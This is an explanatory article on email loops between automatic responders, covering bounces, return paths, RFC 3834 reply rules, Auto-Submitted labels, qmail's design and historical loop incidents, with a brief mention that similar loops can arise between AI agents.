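# Mail loops between automatic responders, and how to stop them among email programs and AI agents

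## How automatic replies turn into loops

A mail loop is a series of email messages in which programs keep triggering each other. One program answers or forwards a message, another reacts to the result, and the exchange continues until someone intervenes or a machine runs out of storage space. Users of the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, were telling each other about such loops by 1983, and mail engineers have been developing conventions to prevent them ever since. Similar loops can occur outside email, between chat bots or between AI agents (programs built on a language model that read messages and decide what to send).

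### The parts of an email

An email has a header, a body and an envelope. The header is the block of labelled lines at the top: From, To, Subject, Date, and others that mail programs usually hide. The envelope is separate from the header, and most people never see it. It holds two addresses that one mail server gives another when it hands over the message: the recipient's address and the return path, which is where failure reports and automatic replies go.

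The return path is often the same as the From address, but it can differ. For example, a newsletter may have an editor's name in the From line and a return path that leads to a program that removes dead addresses. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (RFC 3834; Moore, 2004), the internet standard on automatic replies, explains the difference. The From line identifies the author, and a person's reply goes there by default, while the return path is meant for delivery reports and other automatic responses. The server that makes the final delivery copies the return path into the header so that later programs can read it.

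Every server that handles a message also adds a Received line, with its own name and the time, to the top of the header. These lines show the message's route from bottom to top.

When a server cannot deliver a message, it sends a report called a bounce to the message's return path. The bounce has an empty, or null, return path, which signals that other systems should send nothing back. Without that convention, an undeliverable bounce would cause a second bounce, and that one might cause a third.

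A responder is a program that automatically sends a message in response to one it receives. Moore sorts responders by whom they act for. A personal responder acts for one person, and the vacation notice is the most common kind. A service responder gives people something they requested by mail, such as a file. A group responder acts for a set of addresses, for example when an organisation's virus scanner notifies the senders of infected mail.

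Forwarding rules and mailing lists pass mail on without answering it. A forwarding rule sends all mail that arrives at one address to another, and a mailing list sends a copy to each subscriber. Bernstein (1997) distinguishes the two by their return paths in *Tools in the war on mail loops*, a design note for the mail server qmail. A forwarding rule keeps the original sender's return path, while a list normally substitutes its own.

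### Two people on vacation

Suppose Ana and Ben both have simple vacation responders that answer every message. Ben is already away. Ana turns on her responder, sends Ben one last message and leaves.

1. Ben's server delivers Ana's message. His responder writes a new message, "I am away until the 20th", and sends it to Ana.
2. Ana's server delivers the notice. Her responder does not distinguish it from a letter, so it writes a new message of its own, "I am on vacation", and sends it to Ben.
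3. Ben's responder receives that notice and sends Ana another copy of his.
4. Ana's responder answers the copy, and the exchange carries on from step 3.

This is a reply loop, in which two or more responders answer each other's replies. Each program does what its owner asked, and the problem arises from their interaction. Moore cites this arrangement, with a responder at each end, as a reason to choose an automatic reply's return path carefully.

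*Problems with automatic ("answering machine") mail responders* (dm, 1985) describes a loop between two ARPANET users. The second admired the first one's answering program, installed a copy, wrote to say so and went on vacation. The two programs answered each other until one of the machines ran out of disk space. *Mail security* (Withington, 1983) tells a similar story about two professors on sabbatical, whose automatic notices slowed the whole network to a halt. Withington begins with "Supposedly", and neither account gives a date or a message count. They may well be retellings of the same event, or a story that grew as people repeated it. They do show that users understood the mechanism by the early 1980s.

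### A message that goes in circles

Forwarding can cause a loop even without an automatic responder. If Ana's work account forwards to her home account, and her home account forwards to work, a message sent to either will go back and forth between them. Mailing lists can also create loops. In *Overlay networks* (Crocker, 2025), Steve Crocker, who took part in the early ARPANET, describes a loop in which people did the forwarding. His group and the developers of the MERIT network in Michigan had put each other on their distribution lists, the clerks at each site forwarded everything, and the group's own documents came back to it.

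In a well-preserved example from 14 June 1983, a message to Unix-Wizards, a mailing list for Unix programmers, looped between SRI-UNIX, at the research institute SRI in California, and BRL-VGR, at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland. Muha (1983), in *If I get one more of these I'll scream!!!*, reproduced the message's header the same day, and its eight Received lines are enough to reconstruct the loop. SRI-UNIX received the message at 9:55 Eastern time, and BRL-VGR received it at 9:59. BRL-VGR then sent it back to SRI-UNIX, which returned it at 10:40. This happened twice more, at 11:22 and 11:53, making three round trips in a little under two hours. A later copy, in *bouncing messages* (1983), shows a fourth, ending at 12:26.

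Readers of the list repeatedly received Withington's anecdote about the two professors, and Muha's post joked about somebody being on a fifth copy. Mike Muuss of the Ballistic Research Laboratory announced a fix within a day. In *Mail Suggestions*, Muuss (1983) wrote that he had caused the problem by doing something stupid that somebody had asked him to do. He also asked subscribers not to write to the list about a loop while it was still running, because their complaints added to the traffic.

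The two kinds of loop leave different evidence. In a forwarding loop, a single message travels and keeps a record of its route. Bernstein's relays, the programs that pass mail from server to server, each add one Received line to the header and change almost nothing else. By the time the 1983 message reached BRL-VGR for the fourth time, its header already listed that machine several times. A server can count the Received lines and stop a message that has too many, which is the idea behind hop limits.

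Each message in a reply loop is delivered only once. A bounce or vacation notice gets a new header, with a new date and Received lines for its own delivery only. The hop count therefore restarts at zero with every reply, so the ten-thousandth notice from Ben looks as new as the first. Some of qmail's responders do copy the old Received lines into the reply, and Moore recommends that every automatic reply identify the message it answers in its In-Reply-To and References fields. But these partial exceptions depend on the program that writes the reply, whereas in a forwarding loop ordinary delivery adds the Received lines.

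### Gain

How far a loop runs depends mostly on its gain, *m*, the average number of new automatic messages that each automatic message causes. One automatic message causes an average of *m* more, those cause *m*² between them, and the *n*th round after the first message contains *m*ⁿ. The expected total, including the first message, is 1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + ….

When *m* is below 1, the chain dies out, and the expected number of messages is 1/(1−*m*). If each message has a four-in-five chance of drawing one reply, *m* is 0.8 and the expected length is five messages. The expected length rises steeply as *m* approaches 1, reaching ten messages at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. Some chains also run much longer than the average. At 0.8, roughly one in ninety goes past twenty messages.

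Ana's and Ben's responders can have different gains, and whether a loop between them continues depends on the product of the two. If Ana's program answers everything but Ben's doesn't answer automatic mail, the product is zero and the loop stops. One responder that doesn't answer automatic mail is therefore enough to protect a pair. This is largely why conventions help even when many programs don't follow them.

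At a gain of exactly 1, where every message gets one reply, the loop continues at a constant rate set by the delay. If the gain is 1 only on average, with some messages getting no reply and others two, any particular chain will eventually end by chance, although the expected total number of messages has no limit. Two responders that each take five seconds to reply produce one message every five seconds, or 17,280 a day. dm noted with relief that the same loop would have run much more slowly on UUCP, a network whose computers connected only every few hours. If a calendar program sends Ben a reminder from Ana's account while the loop is running, the reminder starts a second chain alongside the first and doubles the daily total.

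Loops can run faster than one message every five seconds. In *Cascading Autoresponder Loops* (2002), an exchange on the mailing list for the mail server Exim, a user whose own address had a responder reported that writing to an automated support desk brought him about 300 support tickets or other automatic replies in ten minutes, or one every two seconds. If his responder answered each of them, the pair exchanged about one message a second, five times the rate in the example above.

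A loop with a gain of 1 can still flood people with mail if each message goes to many of them. In early 1989 Jim Carson of Rice University went away and left a vacation program running. It received a message from SunSpots, a mailing list for users of Sun computers, and its reply went to everyone on the list, including Carson. The program then answered its own reply. Only one responder took part, and each reply triggered just one more, however many mailboxes it reached. Carson explained the loop to subscribers in *Having fun in KY, wish you were here* (Carson, 1989) after a reader asked why he had received 48 copies. The list's moderator, Bill LeFebvre, suspected that the program could not write to the file where it was supposed to record whom it had already answered.

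If a second subscriber had been running the same faulty program, each notice would have caused two more, for a gain of 2. When the gain is above 1, the number of messages in each round grows exponentially. With a gain of 2, the tenth round contains 1,024 messages and the twentieth more than a million.

Programmers call this case "sorcerer's apprentice mode". Moore warns of it and takes the definition from the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, which describes a bug in which "the receipt of a message causes multiple messages to be sent", each of which triggers the same bug on arrival. Ana and Ben's loop does not qualify, since each notice causes only one other. The dictionary traces the phrase to Goethe's poem, by way of the film *Fantasia*, and notes that people use it especially of loops among bounces. In the poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to carry water, cannot make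 it stop and splits it with an axe, after which he has two brooms carrying water. Moore recommends that an automatic reply should in general have a single recipient, partly to prevent this multiplication.

Forwarding can also multiply messages. Bernstein imagines a user with three accounts who wants all his mail in all three places, so he has each account forward to the other two. Every copy that arrives then produces two more. A hop limit makes this loop finite, but the number of messages can still be enormous. If the servers reject a message only after 50 hops and have no other protection, the original sender will receive 2 to the power 50 bounces, or 1,125,899,906,842,624.

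### Why nobody notices

In a mail loop, the ten-thousandth reply costs the sender about as little as the first. If Ana's program had to buy a stamp for each notice, the bill would reach her within days, and if stamps became more expensive with demand, the rising price would stop the loop. The people whose accounts are involved are also, almost by definition, not reading their mail. A disk may eventually fill up, as in dm's story, but only after the damage is done. Catching a loop earlier requires looking at the traffic: the number of messages between the same two addresses, any header label that marks a message as automatic, and the timing, since programs reply at regular intervals and at all hours.

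All of these can fail together. Von Rospach (2001), in *mail loops*, describes a loop on his own site that ran for more than three months between Majordomo, a program that manages mailing lists and takes commands by email, and a responder announcing that its owner no longer worked there. Majordomo replied that it did not recognise the command, the responder repeated its announcement, and each reply included the whole previous message. The responder also replaced the subject line and removed the message ID and every reference to earlier mail, which left no label to search for.

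A daily limit on messages would not have helped much either. Another participant in the discussion had proposed a cap of ten messages per user per day. Von Rospach objected that it would regularly shut out busy correspondents such as himself. The loop's round trip took about two hours at first, so each side sent about twelve messages a day, but it slowed to about eighteen hours as the message grew. Once a round trip took more than two hours and twenty-four minutes, each side was sending fewer than ten messages a day, and the cap would have missed the loop.

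Only the message's size kept growing, from about 2 kilobytes to 90 megabytes. His figures are not quite consistent. He recalled the two sides adding 12 kilobytes per round trip, and at that rate, reaching 90 megabytes would have taken around 7,500 trips, or some twenty months even at two hours each. Either the additions became larger over time or the loop was much older than he thought. He found it only because he was working on his mail server and wondered why a 90-megabyte email was there. The server would have rejected the message once it reached 100 megabytes.

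## Deciding whether to reply, and to which address

The simplest way for a responder to avoid a loop is to not answer certain messages. Moore's first rule on when to reply is that a responder MUST NOT blindly answer everything it receives. In internet standards, a capitalized MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a rule that a programmer may break for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. Most of the rules on automatic replies are SHOULDs or MAYs, so two programs can both comply and still treat the same message differently.

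### Who expects an automatic reply

Moore's three classes of responder need different rules because their correspondents expect different things. People and programs write to a service responder, such as a file server, to get an automatic answer. The answer can be long or readable only by software. If the same person asks for two files within an hour, the server should answer both requests.

Someone who writes to Ana expects a reply from her and hasn't asked for her vacation notice. The notice should therefore be short and in plain text, and a second copy an hour later would be a nuisance. Group responders also send unrequested replies. The main difference is that an administrator sets one policy for everybody's mail, while Ana can set the policy for her personal responder.

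Several of the checks below therefore apply only to personal and group responders. Moore sets separate restrictions for service responders, which SHOULD NOT answer extremely malformed requests. They also SHOULD NOT send more than a few kilobytes, or do anything with side effects such as adding a person to a mailing list, unless there is good reason to think the owner of the address asked for it.

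### The checks

A message has to pass every check to get a reply, so the order makes no difference to the outcome.

A responder can first check the Auto-Submitted field, a header label for mail that a program sent. It SHOULD NOT answer a message in which this field has any value except "no". The vacation program that Moore sketches is stricter and ignores any message that has the field at all. This check ends the loop between Ana and Ben after a single notice, if Ben's program adds the label.

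The responder next checks the return path and MUST NOT reply if it is null. This is the only absolute prohibition among the checks, and it has a practical basis, since the reply would have no address to go to. It keeps vacation programs from answering bounces, and from answering each other as long as they send their notices with a null return path.

Some programs neither label their mail nor use a null return path, but can be recognized by their addresses. A responder MAY refuse to write to MAILER-DAEMON, the name that mail servers traditionally use for themselves in bounces, or to addresses that begin with "owner-" or end in "-request", which usually belong to mailing-list software. Showalter and Freed (2008), in *Sieve Email Filtering*, make this option a requirement for vacation notices in Sieve, a language for writing mail-filtering rules. Every implementation MUST keep a list of addresses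 that never get a notice. Programmers choose the contents, but the standard suggests including "majordomo". The responder in Von Rospach's three-month loop might never have answered Majordomo if it had kept such a list.

Matching names is guesswork, and it can miss a program's address or exclude a person's. Showalter and Freed warn against automatically excluding POSTMASTER, which looks like a program's address but usually leads to a person who would want to know that Ana is away.

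The fourth check is whether the sender wrote to Ana in particular. Her program SHOULD NOT send an absence notice unless one of her addresses appears in To, Cc, Bcc or the equivalent fields of a re-sent message. Mail from a mailing list normally has the list's address there instead. A program with this check would probably have ignored both the SunSpots message that started Carson's loop in 1989 and his own notice when it came back through the list.

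Under this rule, some real correspondents get no notice. A blind copy often arrives without the recipient's address in its header, though Moore reports that the rule has worked well in practice, perhaps because people rarely send blind copies. Ana also has to tell the program about every address that forwards to her mailbox. Showalter and Freed acknowledge that this may be impossible if one of those addresses accepts endless variants, such as ana+shopping and ana+travel, but they still make the check a MUST.

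Finally, the program looks for signs of spam. Moore's sketch ignores mail that carries a spam or advertising label, and mail with an executable attachment. The formal rule makes this optional: a responder MAY refuse any message whose header or content, including mailing-list headers, suggests that a reply would be inappropriate. Ignoring spam breaks few loops by itself, but the return path on spam is often false, so a reply would reach a stranger or a stranger's responder. A reply would also reveal to whoever reads mail at the spammer's chosen address that Ana's mailbox exists and that she is not reading it.

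A responder may still leave a message that passes these checks unanswered if it has already sent that sender a notice within a set period, seven days by default. A personal responder MAY also reply only to known correspondents, which a cautious user might prefer.

### Four messages for Ana

Suppose Ana's address is ana@example.org and four messages arrive while she is away. None looks like spam, and she has not sent anyone a notice yet.

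A colleague writes:

```
Return-Path: <carla@example.org>
From: Carla <carla@example.org>
To: ana@example.org
Subject: Budget meeting
```

A mail server returns something Ana sent before she left:

```
Return-Path: <>
From: Mail Delivery System <MAILER-DAEMON@example.com>
To: ana@example.org
Subject: Undelivered mail
```

Ben's vacation program answers her last message:

```
Return-Path: <ben@example.net>
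From: Ben <ben@example.net>
To: ana@example.org
Subject: Auto: away until the 20th
Auto-Submitted: auto-replied
```

A gardening list sends its newsletter:

```
Return-Path: <owner-gardening@lists.example.com>
From: Dora <dora@example.com>
To: gardening@lists.example.com
Subject: Pruning in March
```

| Message | Automatic label | Null return path | Program's address | Names Ana | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
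| Colleague | no | no | no | yes | reply to carla@example.org |
| Bounce | no | yes | not applicable | yes | no reply |
| Ben's notice | yes | no | no | yes | no reply |
| Newsletter | no | no | yes | no | no reply |

The newsletter fails two checks, so a responder that skips the optional one on program addresses still won't reply. The bounce has no "auto-replied" label, which Moore permits but does not require on delivery reports, but its null return path is enough to rule out a reply.

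The label is the only thing that keeps Ana's program from answering Ben's notice. If Ben's program were an older one that left out the label, Ana's program couldn't distinguish the notice from Carla's message and would answer it. Whether a loop followed would then depend on how Ben's program handles incoming mail and what Ana's reply contained.

### Choosing the address

Ana's program sends its reply to the return path. Many programs have instead used an address from another line of the header, but those lines serve other purposes.

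The From line may list several authors. People usually set Reply-To to show where they want other people to reply. A subscriber might set it to a whole mailing list so that everyone sees the discussion, and a vacation program that followed it would announce Ana's absence to the entire list. The Sender line identifies whoever sent the message but need not contain an address that accepts replies. Moore concludes that the return path is the only address in the header that a program can expect to be suitable for a reply nobody anticipated. For the newsletter above, the return path leads to the list's manager, not to Dora or her readers.

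Service responders have more choice of address, because their users know that they are writing to a program. They MAY reply to the From address, or to an address inside the request, if the specification for the service defines exactly how this works, but they too SHOULD NOT use the Reply-To address.

Moore's single-recipient rule is a SHOULD. Together with a limit of one reply per message, it keeps a responder's gain from exceeding 1. Templeton's *Autresponse Standards* adds that a message to several recipients should draw only one response. Otherwise, a message to ten people behind the same group responder could bring back ten notices.

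### The reply's own return path

Ana's reply also needs a return path. If that path is null, Ana won't receive a bounce when Carla's mailbox is full, and any responder Carla has won't answer if it follows the rules.

The standards disagree about whether an automatic reply should have a null return path. Moore says that a responder MAY use one, or a special address that never sends replies. Showalter and Freed say that a vacation notice SHOULD have a null return path. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025) is a draft revision of the standard for SMTP, the protocol that mail servers use to pass messages to each other. It reserves the null return path for messages that a standard requires to have one, and says that all others SHOULD have a real return address. No standard strictly requires a null return path for vacation notices, so a programmer who follows Showalter and Freed goes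 against Klensin.

The special address satisfies both Moore and Klensin, and it also breaks loops. If Ben's program fails to recognise Ana's notice as automatic, it sends one reply to an address that discards it. The null return path is better for preventing loops because it avoids that wasted reply and gives Ben's program a signal it can test for.

### Why a bounce cannot bounce

There is no such disagreement about bounces themselves. Suppose Ana writes to one of Ben's colleagues, whose account no longer exists, and her own account closes an hour later.

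1. Ben's server accepts the message, then finds that it cannot deliver it. Under Klensin's rules, the server MUST send a report to the message's return path, which is Ana's address. The report itself MUST have a null return path.
2. Ana's server accepts the report and finds that her mailbox is gone. It would normally send a report of its own, but the return path is null, so it MUST NOT send one.

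The chain ends with one bounce, because a bounce has a gain of zero. Both halves of the rule are necessary. If Ben's server put a real address on its report, the rule would not stop Ana's server from replying, and if Ana's server ignored null return paths, the one on the report would have no effect. The rule also depends on programs that forward mail, which SHOULD NOT replace a null return path with a real one.

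The drawback is that nobody outside Ana's server learns of the second failure. Klensin notes that such a failure usually means there is a problem at the site that should have received the report, so some sites send undeliverable bounces to the person in charge of the mail system. Under the SMTP draft, other automatic programs SHOULD NOT reply to a message with a null return path, which is a weaker rule than the MUST NOT in Moore's standard.

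### Bernstein's general rule

Seven years before Moore's standard, Bernstein reached many of the same conclusions from a single principle. His design for qmail ranks all mail in a fixed order, and any message a program sends must rank below the one that prompted it.

The order has three levels. Normal messages are at the top. Bounces, which have a null return path, are in the middle. Double bounces, which go to the local postmaster when a bounce cannot reach its destination, are at the bottom. Within each level, messages with more hops are lower, so a server that passes a message along moves it down by adding a hop. A new bounce starts again at zero hops, but it must be one level below the message that caused it. There is no level below double bounces, so there can be no triple bounces.

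Bernstein groups vacation programs with the programs that send bounces. Both always send messages with a null return path and never reply to a message that has one. In his scheme, Ana's original message is a normal message and Ben's notice is one level below it. Ana's program therefore will not reply to the notice, and neither program needs a label to prevent the loop.

If every program followed the order and refused mail after 100 hops, no line of messages could continue for more than about 300 steps, because it could only move down the levels and the hop limit would cap the steps at each one. Lines could still branch, as in Bernstein's example of the user with three accounts. Moore's list of checks can't guarantee such a limit because it contains too many SHOULDs and MAYs.

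The guarantee depends on every program taking part, though, and Moore's checks are more useful against programs that don't. If an old vacation program sends a notice from an ordinary address, the notice counts as a normal message in Bernstein's order, and a qmail vacation program would answer it. A label or a telltale address on the notice could have prevented the reply. Bernstein concedes that other machines can subvert any method, but he reports that qmail's programs had repeatedly stopped loops when other machines made typical mistakes.

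The two also disagree about addresses. Bernstein describes another kind of responder, the "replier", which writes to the Reply-To address if there is one, then tries From, and uses the return path only as a last resort. For a personal responder, this is nearly the reverse of Moore's advice. The replier guards against loops by keeping the incoming header, adding a Delivered-To line with its own address, and refusing any message that already has that line. This ends the loop if its reply comes back with the header intact. But a vacation notice normally has a fresh header, so the Delivered-To line is lost. Moore's choice of address is safer when the program at the other end is unknown.

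### Replies to the wrong address

In 2004, Moore noted that some mail systems still sent bounces and other automatic replies to the From address. One cause is a server that fails to record the return path when it delivers a message. Bernstein explains in *Envelope information* that later bounces then go to an invented return path, typically the From address. He calls this a disaster for mailing lists, because the bounce goes to a subscriber instead of the list's manager, who can remove the dead address.

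Replying to the From address also makes the null return path ineffective. If Ben's program never checks the return path, it will answer Ana's notice even if her program set that path to null. Bernstein also found that some mail programs replaced a null return path in transit with an address made from a machine's name. His software discards mail to such addresses on local delivery.

If the Return-Path line is missing, a personal or group responder SHOULD NOT reply to any other address. Moore advises against guessing because a missing line means the server is misconfigured, and guesses have caused trouble before. Ana's correspondents will get no notices until an administrator fixes the server, but that does less harm than a loop.

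### Forged senders

None of these rules can detect a forged return path. If a spammer writes to Ana with Ben's address as the return path and her spam filter misses it, the message looks like Carla's, and Ana's responder sends Ben a notice about mail he never sent. A forger can also try to start a loop between two responders by writing to one with the other's address as the return path. The checks still help here, because the first automatic reply has a label and a null return path, so the second responder should ignore it.

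Mail engineers call bounces that reach people whose addresses were forged backscatter. As Word to the Wise's *DKIM2, Asynchronous Bounces and VERP* (2026) explains, if a server rejects a message while the sending machine is still connected, the rejection goes to that machine, but if it accepts the message and sends a bounce later, the bounce goes to whatever return path the spammer supplied.

Avoiding late bounces has drawbacks, according to *DKIM2* (2025), by Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, who work for the mail providers Fastmail, Yahoo and Google. Some servers scan each message while the sender waits, which limits how long the analysis can take. Others tell unfamiliar senders to try again later, which delays legitimate mail. Providers also fill junk folders with messages they are sure are bad, because some jurisdictions forbid them to discard mail they have accepted. Klensin's draft makes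 an exception to the duty to send bounces. If a message contains hostile content, the default is to send nothing.

The person whose address was forged can also filter automatic replies. Templeton points out that a proper automatic reply gives the ID of the message it answers, so Ben's server can look for that ID in its record of what he sent. If the ID isn't there, the reply probably answers a forged message. This works only with responders that include the ID.

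DKIM2, a proposed system of signatures for email, would prevent bounces from reaching strangers whose addresses were forged. Each organisation that handles a message would sign it, together with the return path and recipient it used, and the return path would have to belong to the organisation that signed. A bounce would then travel back along the signed route, one organisation at a time. The specification, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), is still a draft, and its ninth revision appeared on 1 November 2026. This protection applies to delivery reports, so a vacation program that ignored the signatures could still reply to forged addresses.

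Service responders attract abuse because they are designed to answer strangers. In October 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs received thousands of messages within a few hours from the help desks of hundreds of companies that used the support platform Zendesk, including Discord, NordVPN and *The Washington Post*. Somebody had entered his address in their support forms. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that these companies let anyone open a ticket without proving ownership of the email address given, and that their systems automatically sent a confirmation to that address.

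Moore's checks would have done little to stop this abuse, because each confirmation was a single short reply to one address and no loop was needed. The confirmations repeated the ticket's subject line, as Moore recommends for automatic replies, and the abusers used that line for insults and false legal warnings. Zendesk limited the rate of requests, but the abusers spread theirs across many companies. KrebsOnSecurity argues that the companies should have verified each address before replying. That would have prevented most of the nuisance, though verifying an address usually means sending it a message.

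Attackers also exploit those verification messages. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers abuse legitimate platforms to deliver phishing emails that pass authentication checks*, reports a finding by Cisco Talos, a security research group, that attackers type a fraudulent offer into the name field of a sign-up form and let the website mail it to the victim. They also use bounces. In one case, a failure notice carried a fake file-sharing link to the attacker's intended victim. Moore advises responders not to repeat much of the incoming message, partly to prevent such abuse, but leaves the content of bounces to a separate standard. Bernstein's failure notices include the entire original message.

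## Marking messages as automatic

Ana's program ignored Ben's notice because it had an Auto-Submitted header line. This worked only because Ben's program added the line and Ana's checked for it.

### The field and its values

A header may contain only one Auto-Submitted field. A keyword follows the colon, and parameters may follow the keyword, each after a semicolon. A programmer can also explain in parentheses why the program sent the message:

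```
Auto-Submitted: auto-generated (nightly backup report)
```

The keyword "auto-generated" is for mail that a program sends without having received a message, often on a schedule. A program that answers a message SHOULD use "auto-replied" instead. Replies and bounces MUST NOT carry "auto-generated", though some widely used mail servers were breaking this rule for bounces when Moore wrote. Scheduled reports MUST NOT carry "auto-replied", and neither keyword may appear on mail that a person sent by hand.

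The third keyword, "no", means that a person sent the message. Mail from a person normally SHOULD NOT include the field, but Moore asks that mail programs that support custom header fields let users add it, since that is sometimes useful for testing.

A program that receives any keyword except "no" MAY assume that no person sent the message by hand, even if it doesn't know the keyword. This means that using the wrong keyword does less harm. In a 2012 bug report, a user of Redmine, a project-management program that accepts email, wrote that it was letting through out-of-office replies from his company's Lotus Notes system, which labelled its mail "auto-generated". The developers changed Redmine to ignore every value that begins with "auto-". If Redmine had followed Moore's rule from the start, it would have recognized the replies as automatic despite the wrong keyword.

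### A vacation reply, line by line

Here is a correctly marked reply from Ana's program to Carla's message about the budget meeting, as it looks when it reaches Carla:

```
Return-Path: <>
From: Ana <ana@example.org>
To: carla@example.org
Date: Mon, 9 Mar 2026 10:02:11 +0000
Subject: Auto: away until the 16th
Message-ID: <notice-1@example.org>
In-Reply-To: <budget-7@example.org>
References: <budget-7@example.org>
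Auto-Submitted: auto-replied

I am away until Monday 16 March.
```

- **Return-Path:** The vacation program in Moore's example uses a null return path. It also puts NOTIFY=NEVER in the envelope where the server allows it, which asks other servers not to report on the delivery.
- **From:** Ana MUST be able to choose this name and address herself. A program that guessed might reveal her login name or the name of her computer.
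- **To:** This is the return path of Carla's message.
- **Date:** This is the time at which the program wrote the notice, and it says nothing about when Carla's message arrived.
- **Subject:** The prefix "Auto:" is for human readers, and software SHOULD NOT treat it as evidence that a program sent the message. Moore's general rule puts Carla's subject after the prefix, but his example program puts Ana's own text there.
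- **Message-ID:** The notice is a new message, so it gets a new ID.
- **In-Reply-To and References:** Both give the ID of Carla's message, so her mail program can show the notice next to it.
- **Auto-Submitted:** This line tells other responders not to answer.

There is no Reply-To line because the program adds one only if Ana sets it, for instance to send urgent questions to a colleague. In Moore's example, the body also includes a short summary of the incoming message.

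### A fourth value for notifications

A new keyword appeared within five years, although Moore had thought that unlikely. Leiba and Haardt (2009), in *Sieve Notification Mechanism*, added "auto-notified" for messages that filtering scripts send when certain mail arrives. For example, Ana might have her work account alert her home address whenever her manager writes. Neither of the older keywords fits this alert well, because it results from an incoming message but isn't an answer to its sender.

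Two accounts that notify each other could loop just as two vacation programs can. The null return path helps less here, because notification systems MUST allow messages that have one to trigger a notification, so the label matters more. Every notification MUST carry "auto-notified", and systems SHOULD NOT send notifications about labelled mail. As a second safeguard, if the triggering message has a null return path, the notification MUST have one too.

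The new keyword also requires a parameter that identifies the script's owner:

```
Auto-Submitted: auto-notified; owner-email="ana@example.org"
```

A script can give a code instead of the address, so that only the owner's mail provider can identify the owner. Either way, someone who receives unwanted notifications can complain, and the provider can find a forgotten script and turn it off. None of the other keywords requires anything similar.

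Leiba and Haardt also set up an official list of keywords, *Auto-Submitted Header Field Keywords* (2008), kept by IANA, the organisation that maintains the internet's registries. It has only these four values and last changed in February 2009. Templeton suggested separate classes for errors, warnings and challenges (requests that senders prove they are human), but the list has never included them.

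### Palme's counter

The idea came from X.400, a mail system designed by the international standards bodies ISO and ITU. X.400 messages could carry a similar mark, and a standard for gateways between X.400 and internet mail included an "Autosubmitted" field for gateways only. *Additional RFC 822 heading attributes* (Palme, 1995) proposed the field for all internet mail.

Jacob Palme, of Stockholm University, made the proposal in an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed. His first draft had the three values that Moore later adopted and a fourth, "auto-forwarded". Vacation programs were not to answer mail labelled "auto-replied".

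By May 1997 Palme had dropped "auto-forwarded" and added a way for programs to answer each other without looping forever. In Palme (1997), in *The auto-submitted e-mail header fields*, a program that answers an automatic message MUST label its answer "inter-application", followed by a number. The number is one higher than that of the message it answers, and an automatic message without a number counts as zero. If Ana's and Ben's programs had followed this draft, their exchange would have looked like this:

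| Message | Auto-Submitted value | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's letter to Ben | none | none |
| Ben's notice | auto-replied | 0 |
| Ana's notice in answer | inter-application 1 | 1 |
| Ben's second notice | inter-application 2 | 2 |
| Ana's second notice | inter-application 3 | 3 |

Palme's number would have passed from each message to its reply, unlike the hop count. In an earlier version of the draft, the number counted down and loop control was left to the sender. Palme made it count up instead so that the recipient could decide when to stop.

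The May draft did not specify how a recipient should decide. Two months later, *Loop control for the Auto-Submitted e-mail header* (Palme, 1997) moved the number to a parameter called "loopstep" and explained that a program could refuse to answer once the number rose above a limit, which each application would set for itself. If Ana's and Ben's programs refused to answer any message with a count above 3, Ben's third notice, with a count of 4, would be the last of five automatic messages.

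The counter works only if both programs pass it on. Suppose Ben's program labels every notice "auto-replied" but doesn't include a number. Ana's program then counts each of his notices as zero and always answers with a 1, so the count never reaches the limit. Palme warned that the number should not replace other protections against loops.

In July 1997 he called the counter "controversial", without saying what the objections were. He separated it from the main proposal so that the label could become a standard while the counter remained an experiment. The counter's draft was last revised in March 1998 and then expired.

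The main proposal continued without it. Its last version, *The Auto-Submitted and Expires Headers in E-mail* (Palme, 1999), had a different parameter, "increment", which gave the number of seconds since the sender last produced a similar automatic message for anyone. A weather report issued every six hours would carry "increment=21600". A vacation program caught in a fast loop might send "increment=5", which another program could recognise as suspicious without keeping any record of earlier messages.

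Moore recounts that the draft passed the IETF's last call for comments without significant objections, then stalled over insubstantial ones. It also expired. His own 2004 definition slightly simplifies Palme's, "with some text stolen outright", and omits the counter and the increment.

Moore discouraged any automatic answer to an automatic message, so he didn't need a counter. If every program labels its mail and follows that rule, a chain contains only one automatic message. Palme's last draft had asked for this restraint only from programs meant to answer people.

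Moore's SHOULD NOT also restricts programs that have good reason to write to each other. One of Palme's examples was a weather station that mails its readings to a database. If the readings are labeled as automatic, the database goes against Moore's rule by sending an automatic receipt. Leaving the label off would avoid this but remove the protection against loops. Moore allows a responder to ask for replies at an address where another responder reads them, and says that such programs MUST prevent loops, but he doesn't explain how. Palme's number would have been one way, and designers of AI agents have returned to the idea.

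### Older and rival marks

Many vacation programs that predate Moore's standard look for a Precedence line with a value such as "bulk", "junk" or "list". No standard defines this line. When a user asked Mozilla to add "Precedence: bulk" to automatic mail that his vacation program might answer, another participant objected that an earlier IETF document called the line "Non-standard, controversial, discouraged". Moore recommends no particular use of it, but he lets responders add it for older programs. His example program refuses mail with any of those three values.

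Microsoft has its own field, X-Auto-Response-Suppress, which lets a sender choose which automatic messages it doesn't want. According to Microsoft's *Auto Response Suppress*, "OOF" turns off out-of-office notices, "AutoReply" turns off other automatic replies, further codes cover delivery reports and read receipts, and "All" turns off everything. Under Microsoft's *Suppression of Automatic Replies*, a sender can get the same effect by adding a Precedence line with any value.

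That last rule conflicts with practice elsewhere. Tournoij (2015), a programmer, ran his own detector for automatic mail over about 100,000 messages. He found some with "Precedence: normal" and advises against drawing any conclusion from the field's presence alone. He also found X-Loop, which usually contains an address that should not receive the mail but sometimes just contains "yes", and X-Autoreply, which always seemed to contain "yes". Both fields were fairly rare.

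Microsoft's field is easy to misread, because it is a request for no automatic replies and doesn't indicate whether a person or a program wrote the message. Jitbit, a company that makes help-desk software, used the field to filter out useless mail, and the filter discarded "tens of perfectly good emails" the same day, as Al Farakh recounts in *Detecting Outlook autoreply/out-of-office emails and X-Auto-Response-Suppress header*. Tournoij recommends checking the field only when deciding whether to send an automatic reply, where a mistake means that someone misses a vacation notice, rather than that a customer's question is lost.

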